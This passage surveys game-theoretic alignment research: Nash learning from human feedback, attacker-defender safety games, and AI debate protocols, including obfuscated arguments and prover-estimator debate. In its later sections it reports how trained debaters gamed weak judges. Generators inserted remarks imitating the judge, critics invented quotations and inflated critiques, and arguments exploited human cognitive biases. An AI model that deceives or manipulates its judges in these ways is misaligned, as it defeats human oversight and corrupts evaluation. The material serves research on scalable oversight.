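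If the first group makes up 30% of people and the others 35% each, A gets a slightly higher score than the rest, and a policy that maximises the score always answers A. A small change in the group sizes would make it always answer B. Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a random person prefers y to y′, and look for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

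where P(π ≻ π′) is the average over answers drawn from the two policies. Since the game is symmetric and the two win rates add up to 1, no rival beats π* more than half the time. In the example, π* answers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%.

As in the consensus game, a KL term can keep the policies near a starting model, here called the reference policy μ:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · D(π, μ) + τ · D(π′, μ)

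The first player maximises this and the second minimises it, so each is penalised for its own distance from μ. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for any positive τ.

### Why learning can go in circles

Suppose three answers beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, with a tie counting as half a win. Without a KL term, the only equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third. A policy starts at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and trains against a copy of itself by exponential weights with η = 2. Against this policy, rock wins 50% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%. The update multiplies their probabilities by e^1, e^1.25 and e^0.75 respectively, then rescales them to 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors.

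| Round | Rock / paper / scissors, no penalty | Rock / paper / scissors, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 25 / 25 |
| 4 | 21 / 61 / 18 | 26 / 37 / 36 |
| 9 | 14 / 10 / 76 | 36 / 33 / 31 |
| 14 | 87 / 7 / 7 | 33 / 33 / 34 |

Without a penalty, the policy comes back to rock after 14 rounds, but further from equilibrium than it started. Subtracting ½ from each answer's win rate gives three values that add up to zero, so updating with them leaves the product of the three probabilities unchanged before rescaling. The values also average zero under the policy, and because the exponential function is convex, the updated weights sum to more than 1. Rescaling therefore shrinks the product in every round, unless the policy is already at equilibrium. The product is largest at equilibrium, where each answer has probability 1/3, so the policy keeps moving away from it. Smaller steps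 slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it.

The average of the first 14 policies, including the initial one, behaves much better, at 33% rock, 29% paper and 38% scissors. In general, a policy that plays against itself wins exactly half the time. If its average regret per round is at most ε, no fixed answer would have won more than ½ + ε of the time against the sequence of policies. An answer's average win rate against that sequence equals its win rate against the average policy, so no answer beats the average policy more than ½ + ε of the time. With suitable step sizes, ε shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds.

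### How a penalty makes the last policy converge

With the KL term, the update for mirror descent becomes

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

The factor (1 − ητ) pulls the policy back towards μ in every round. In the last column of the table, which uses τ = 0.2 and a uniform μ, the policy still rotates but spirals inwards.

The penalised game is also strongly monotone. Chen and colleagues' convergence proof for peer elicitation needed this property, but their payment lacked it. Because the game is zero-sum, the two players' preference terms cancel in the sum that defines monotonicity. Each player's KL term contributes −τ[D(π, π′) + D(π′, π)], which is negative unless the two policies are identical. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the unique solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of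 players who favour better actions but don't always choose the best one.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. Their theorem states that with step sizes η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)),

D(π*_τ, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

where π*_τ is the equilibrium of the penalised game. This guarantees last-iterate convergence, but only for a policy stored as a table and with exact win rates. With τ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds.

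### Faster rates and their conditions

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) shrinks the error by a constant factor per round. The algorithm takes a trial step, measures the win rates there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. With exact win rates, the divergence from equilibrium after T rounds is at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value.

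The step size η can be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1) for n possible answers. With τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step size, the error bound halves every 49 rounds for three answers, but takes about 14,000 rounds to halve for 1,000 answers. A language model can write far more than 1,000 different paragraphs, so the rate is fast for a short list of candidates but gives little assurance about free-form text. If the win rates are noisy estimates, the error stops shrinking at a level that depends on the noise.

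Learning can also converge without a penalty. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study a version of exponential weights that uses the previous round's payoffs to predict the next round's. After an initial period, its last iterate approaches an equilibrium of the original game exponentially fast. They assume that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability, which is true of rock-paper-scissors but not when one answer is worse than all the others.

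How fast learning converges also depends on how circular the preferences are. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) measure how far preferences are from being a difference between two scores. They prove that mirror descent converges exponentially fast, at a rate set by this distance, if the step size is chosen to suit it. When the distance is small, the first step nearly reproduces an RLHF solution, and the second includes most of the correction for circular preferences.

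Real training changes a network's weights and samples a limited number of comparisons. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove last-iterate convergence with high probability for policies controlled by shared parameters, under conditions on how smoothly the policy responds to them. Simple self-play also needs a large enough KL penalty, and progress in their experiments was uneven with a small one. They remove this requirement by adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. For a game with many prompts, the number of comparisons needed to reach error ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Some error also remains if the network can't represent the right policy well.

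The practical version of this method, Nash Prox, replaces the recent policy with a moving average of past weights. Tiapkin and colleagues used it to train Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. With a larger Gemma model as the judge, the trained model's answers beat those of two competing methods 53% and 56% of the time.

Learning is harder when the learner observes payoffs only for the answers it gives. For a broad class of two-player zero-sum games, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives an error that falls like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so here too halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds.

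### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, let each of n policies compete against all the others. Each player takes the geometric average of the others' policies and then raises the probability of answers that do well against them:

πᵢ,t+1(y) ∝ [∏_{j≠i} πⱼ,t(y)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp{(η/(n−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} P(y ≻ πⱼ,t)}

Wu and colleagues state that the average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T if all the players share one preference model. This guarantee is weaker than the last-iterate results for two players. If all the players also start from the same reference policy, they stay identical, so the extra players make no difference. The formula reduces to exponential weights against a copy of oneself, and the policies in rock-paper-scissors still spiral outwards. In practice, Wu and colleagues use earlier versions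 of the model as opponents, which does change the training. They also test players with different preference models, but have no formal guarantee for that case.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that its game with k + 1 players has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. The game may also have equilibria in which the players use different policies, so the problem of reaching the right equilibrium can return when there are more than two players.

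### When the judges prefer a false answer

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false answer, and judges prefer the false one 70% of the time because it sounds more confident. A policy that always gives the false answer wins 70% of comparisons with the true answer and ties with itself, so no rival beats it more than half the time. This policy is the only equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

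Learning converges quickly to the false answer. Its win rate is 0.7 against a truthful opponent and 0.5 against an untruthful one, while the true answer's win rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The false answer is therefore ahead by 0.2 whatever the opponent does, and exponential weights add 0.2η to its log-odds each round. With η = 1, a model that starts by giving the true answer 90% of the time gives the false one more than 99% of the time after 34 rounds.

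The KL term moves the equilibrium back towards the reference policy. As Zhou, Fazel and Du's equilibrium condition implies,

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

so the penalised equilibrium multiplies the reference policy's odds of the false answer by e^(0.2/τ). The table gives the probability of the false answer at equilibrium.

| Reference policy gives the false answer | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
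|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% | over 99.9% |

For any positive τ, training makes the false answer more likely. A large penalty protects the truth only by keeping the model's answers close to what they were before training, so it would equally preserve a false answer that the judges wanted to correct.

The game can also improve accuracy. With two answers per question, the equilibrium without a penalty gives the true answer every time on exactly those questions where most judges prefer it, even if the majority is only 51%. Whether or not it is accurate, the equilibrium isn't truthful reporting, because the generator's own signal doesn't enter the payoff and can influence the penalised equilibrium only through μ.

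RLHF has the same weakness. It would turn the 70% preference into a score gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and, with the same τ, move the model towards the false answer even faster than the game does. Debate is also a zero-sum game, but its players argue for their answers, whereas the judge here receives only the answers.

Published tests of these methods mostly measure preference as well. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Direct Nash Optimization method and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B. Three rounds raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. But GPT-4o also rated the training answers and judged the final comparison, so part of the gain may reflect its particular preferences. Tsai and colleagues also report that the practical algorithm departs from the theory it approximates.

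### Limits on any payoff built from preferences

A designer might hope to repair the game by rewarding some other function Ψ of the win rate, for example one that counts narrow victories less. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine all such functions. They call an answer a Condorcet winner if it beats every other answer in more than half of comparisons. They prove that the game without a KL term always selects the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if

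Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½

In the 70% example, the false answer is the Condorcet winner, so every such payoff selects it. A payoff that selected the true answer would have to violate the condition, and it would then select the false answer on a question where 70% of judges prefer the true one. As with inverted labels in peer prediction, the payoff contains no information to distinguish the two cases.

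When preferences are circular, there may be no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. Shi and colleagues prove that, for Ψ continuous at ½, equilibria stay inside this set if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½. The ordinary win rate, Ψ(t) = t, meets both conditions. But if three false answers beat one another in a circle and each beats the true answer, the Smith set contains only the false answers, so the equilibrium gives the true answer zero probability.

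Even this guarantee requires a preference model whose two win rates for a pair of responses add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't ensure this. Selecting a Condorcet winner requires less, because a learned model only has to identify which response the majority prefers in each comparison.

The game also can't simply reproduce the judges' division of opinion, which would keep the true answer at 30% in the example. Shi and colleagues consider payoff rules that give every tie the same constant payoff and otherwise depend smoothly on the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities. They prove that no single rule of this kind makes every possible target the game's only equilibrium. The result doesn't cover games with a KL term. Adding one to the example, with a uniform reference policy, τ = 1 and a payoff of log(P/(1 − P)), gives an equilibrium of exactly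 70% false and 30% true.

### An attacker and a defender

Another zero-sum game trains a model to resist harmful requests. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a reward model rates the exchange from −1 to 1. The defender tries to raise the rating and the attacker tries to lower it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that if the two policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt has a rating of at least zero, which counts as safe.

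At equilibrium, no prompt gives the defender a lower expected rating than the prompts the attacker sends. If the defender always has an acceptable reply, such as a refusal, its expected rating on those prompts is at least zero, so its expected rating on every other prompt is also at least zero.

*MAGIC* (2026) makes a similar claim for a game in which the defender moves after reading the prompt. At equilibrium, the defender must give the best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Both results assume convergence and don't prove that training achieves it. They also define safety by the reward model's rating, so a defender that says Sydney is the capital of Australia counts as "safe" if the reward model checks only for harm.

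## Debate between two models before a judge

In a preference game the judge reads only the answers, so a false answer that sounds better wins. Debate gives the other side a chance to explain what is wrong with it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue in front of a judge who may know far less than either of them:

1. Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
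2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1, so the game is zero-sum.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models debate where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, which is much easier than comparing everything about the two places. After training, a developer can use a model's opening answer without running a debate.

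The payoff does not include either debater's own signal. If debate works, it rewards accurate answers directly, and a debater that truthfully reports a mistaken belief should lose to one that can show the mistake.

### Why a lie should lose

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For this to make honesty the best strategy, four things must be true:

- Any case for a false answer contains a false step.
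- The opponent can find that step.
- The debaters can narrow the dispute until the judge has only that step to check.
- The judge checks it correctly.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debater must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the process repeats.

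| Range in dispute | Claimed count | True count | Claimed counts for the halves | Opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the win to the opponent. The judge needed only four additions and one primality test. For the primes up to about a million, 20 rounds would be enough. A debater that gave the true count could have defended it on every branch.

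With real debaters and judges, the four conditions hold only some of the time. Suppose the opponent finds the flaw in a false case with probability f, and otherwise has to attack a sound step. The judge upholds an attack on a false step with probability j and an attack on a sound step with probability w. A true case then loses with probability w and a false one with probability fj + (1 − f)w, so honesty raises the chance of winning by

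f · (j − w)

If the opponent finds the flaw in a false answer 90% of the time, and good objections persuade the judge 95% of the time and bad ones 5%, honesty raises a debater's chance of winning by 81 percentage points. If the opponent finds the flaw only 1% of the time, that advantage shrinks to 0.9 points. If bad objections persuade the judge more often than good ones, a debater is more likely to win by lying.

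### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues prove a version of the claim in which an algorithm H replaces the human judge. H must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. More debate lets the same judge settle harder questions:

- With no debaters, the judge computes H(q) for a question q.
- With one debater, the answer is "yes" if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some piece of evidence x satisfies the judge.
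- With one statement from each side, the answer is "yes" if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument x survives every possible reply y.

Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Debate then gives the right answer to every problem in this class if both debaters play optimally. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much work the judge must do, measured by the number of bits of the transcript the judge has to inspect.

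The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. For debates in ordinary language, they say only that one can hope for honesty at every Nash equilibrium. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that they did not formalise or analyse that version of the game.

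### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano had stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, they kept debaters from exploiting ambiguous statements by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

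Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can support this with two subclaims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false, but the honest one can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every small range contains no factor.

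A debater can do something similar in ordinary subjects by choosing subclaims that sound relevant and would support its answer, but have about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest expert may also need a long chain of steps that a single error would invalidate. A dishonest opponent can then claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge will find no errors by checking steps in the honest argument, but will rarely find one in a dishonest argument either, because nearly all of its steps are correct. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time, and in the calculation above this leaves honesty an advantage of less than one point.

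Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Later protocols have taken both approaches.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) assume that a debater can write its argument out in full and that people could check every step given enough time. One debater writes the argument, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can redo the work and compare, so it will find any error. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of each debater that have no access to the rest of the exchange, which makes it hard for a debater to change its story halfway through.

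If checking the full argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, which is only a logarithmic factor more than the check itself. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. The debater on the right side wins against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power, so honest play is a dominant strategy for it. When the task is to find a solution as well as check it, the theorem assumes the honest debaters already have the solution, and the step count excludes the work of finding it.

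Human judgments vary, so a further theorem treats each one as a probability. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, a debater excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, human raters vote, and the debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem requires that if no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final verdict must change by less than Kδ. The right side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of human judgments grows like K².

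"Constant" can still mean very large. With K = 1, the constants in the printed protocol call for about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. (The researchers also checked this theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants.)

The more basic limit is that the protocol needs a written argument. It can't use a model's knowledge if the reasons behind it would take an enormous number of steps to spell out for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both this and judges' consistent errors on some questions as open problems.

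### Estimating where the flaw might be

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a protocol for robust arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to give reasonable odds on where the flaw might be. The prover first states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the original claim is true. Each round then works as follows:

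1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. It breaks the claim into q subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
4. A program draws a set of true-or-false answers from this distribution and works out whether they make the current claim true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse.
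5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator can give the whole claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 75%. If the prover picks one subclaim and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so the obfuscated argument earns it nothing on average.

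The same freedom lets the estimator attack a true argument by spreading a little doubt over many subclaims. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies is enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has ρ = q, because one random error defeats it. Long mathematical proofs have this structure, so they are a poor fit for the protocol.

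For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the paper proves two bounds on the prover's average payoff:

- If the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable, honest play earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator of limited size holds the payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a small error.

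Together, the assumptions imply that at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε bounds both how often the assumptions fail and how far the equilibrium may be from exact. If the prover has no stable argument, the estimator can defeat it even when the claim is true, so the protocol loses some true answers to keep out false ones. Three other researchers, who are co-authors on the July 2026 version, found an error in the original main theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

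This guarantee can require a very large estimator. Its size grows like q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With six subclaims per level, five levels, ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, the factors 2^(3q) and 1/η² alone multiply to more than 10^16. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096, so the training signal is weak. The signal is still stronger than in a recursive debate where the opponent picks subclaims at random, because that opponent would reach a single flaw once in 7,776 (6⁵) debates.

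*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Honesty is again a dominant strategy, and the guarantees hold for every question rather than only on average.

### Whether debate helps a judge

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake. With six random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. The debaters weren't trained, and a search algorithm chose their moves.

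*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes language model experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage a question was about, since the debaters could quote it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic and found smaller gains. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervising and supervised models, but success in all four games fell as the supervised model grew stronger.

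Elasky and colleagues then tested five pairs of models on problems where the judge had all the material. A generator solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

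| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from a single critique rather than from the step-by-step narrowing that the theory relies on.

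Debaters can exploit human judges' cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's argument exploited a cognitive bias, and they sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%). People who mentioned a bias in their explanations sided with that debater just as often (8 of 13 cases). Those who decided by looking for inconsistencies did so in only 2 of 8 cases, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) proposes using several judges, which would help less if they made the same errors.

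### Training debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both sides of a debate. As generator it solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange by voting eight times and was not trained. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared debate training with training the generator alone against the same judge, and with rewarding it for answers that were actually correct.

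| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Generator alone, weak judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, weak judge | 74.7% |
| Reward for right answers | 77.3% |

The results later in training matter more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

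However, the critic did not become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected one. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

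They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Progress was slow, even though the same model quickly learned to classify solutions correctly when its own verdict counted. The main obstacle was therefore persuading the judge of the truth rather than finding the flaw.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split when they trained debaters on easier mathematics. The generator became more accurate, while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

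### Whether training reaches honest debate

No theorem or experiment described here shows training converging to honest debate. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play, and they described a cycle that could prevent it. In this cycle, both debaters become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to expose. One of them then starts lying again and wins.

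Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, so no-regret learning would bring the models' average strategies to an equilibrium. But low regret is much harder to achieve in debate, because a strategy has to specify a reply to every possible exchange. Even at equilibrium, the models would be honest only if the judge is good enough.

The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs its estimator by gradient descent, but this procedure can't be run because every step needs the true answers that the debate is supposed to find. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not how training would find one. The paper assumes a training method that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium, and suggests updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

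*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that the learning objective matters too. If the debater that responds to proposed answers tries to minimise its worst-case losses, all its strategies are equally good by that standard, including never finding a flaw. This is because in the worst case every proposed answer is right, and the debater loses every round whatever it does. In one of the paper's examples, the protocol makes many mistakes with debaters that are optimal in this sense, but few with debaters that minimise regret. This is a reason to prefer regret as the objective, but a training method still has to achieve low regret.

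Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching generators against critics from different stages of training. The critic showed no clear improvement after about 25% of training, and the generator showed none after about 40%. Win rates then stayed fairly steady, with no clear sign of cycling. This is some evidence that debate training can stabilize, but the resulting critic still objected to correct solutions.
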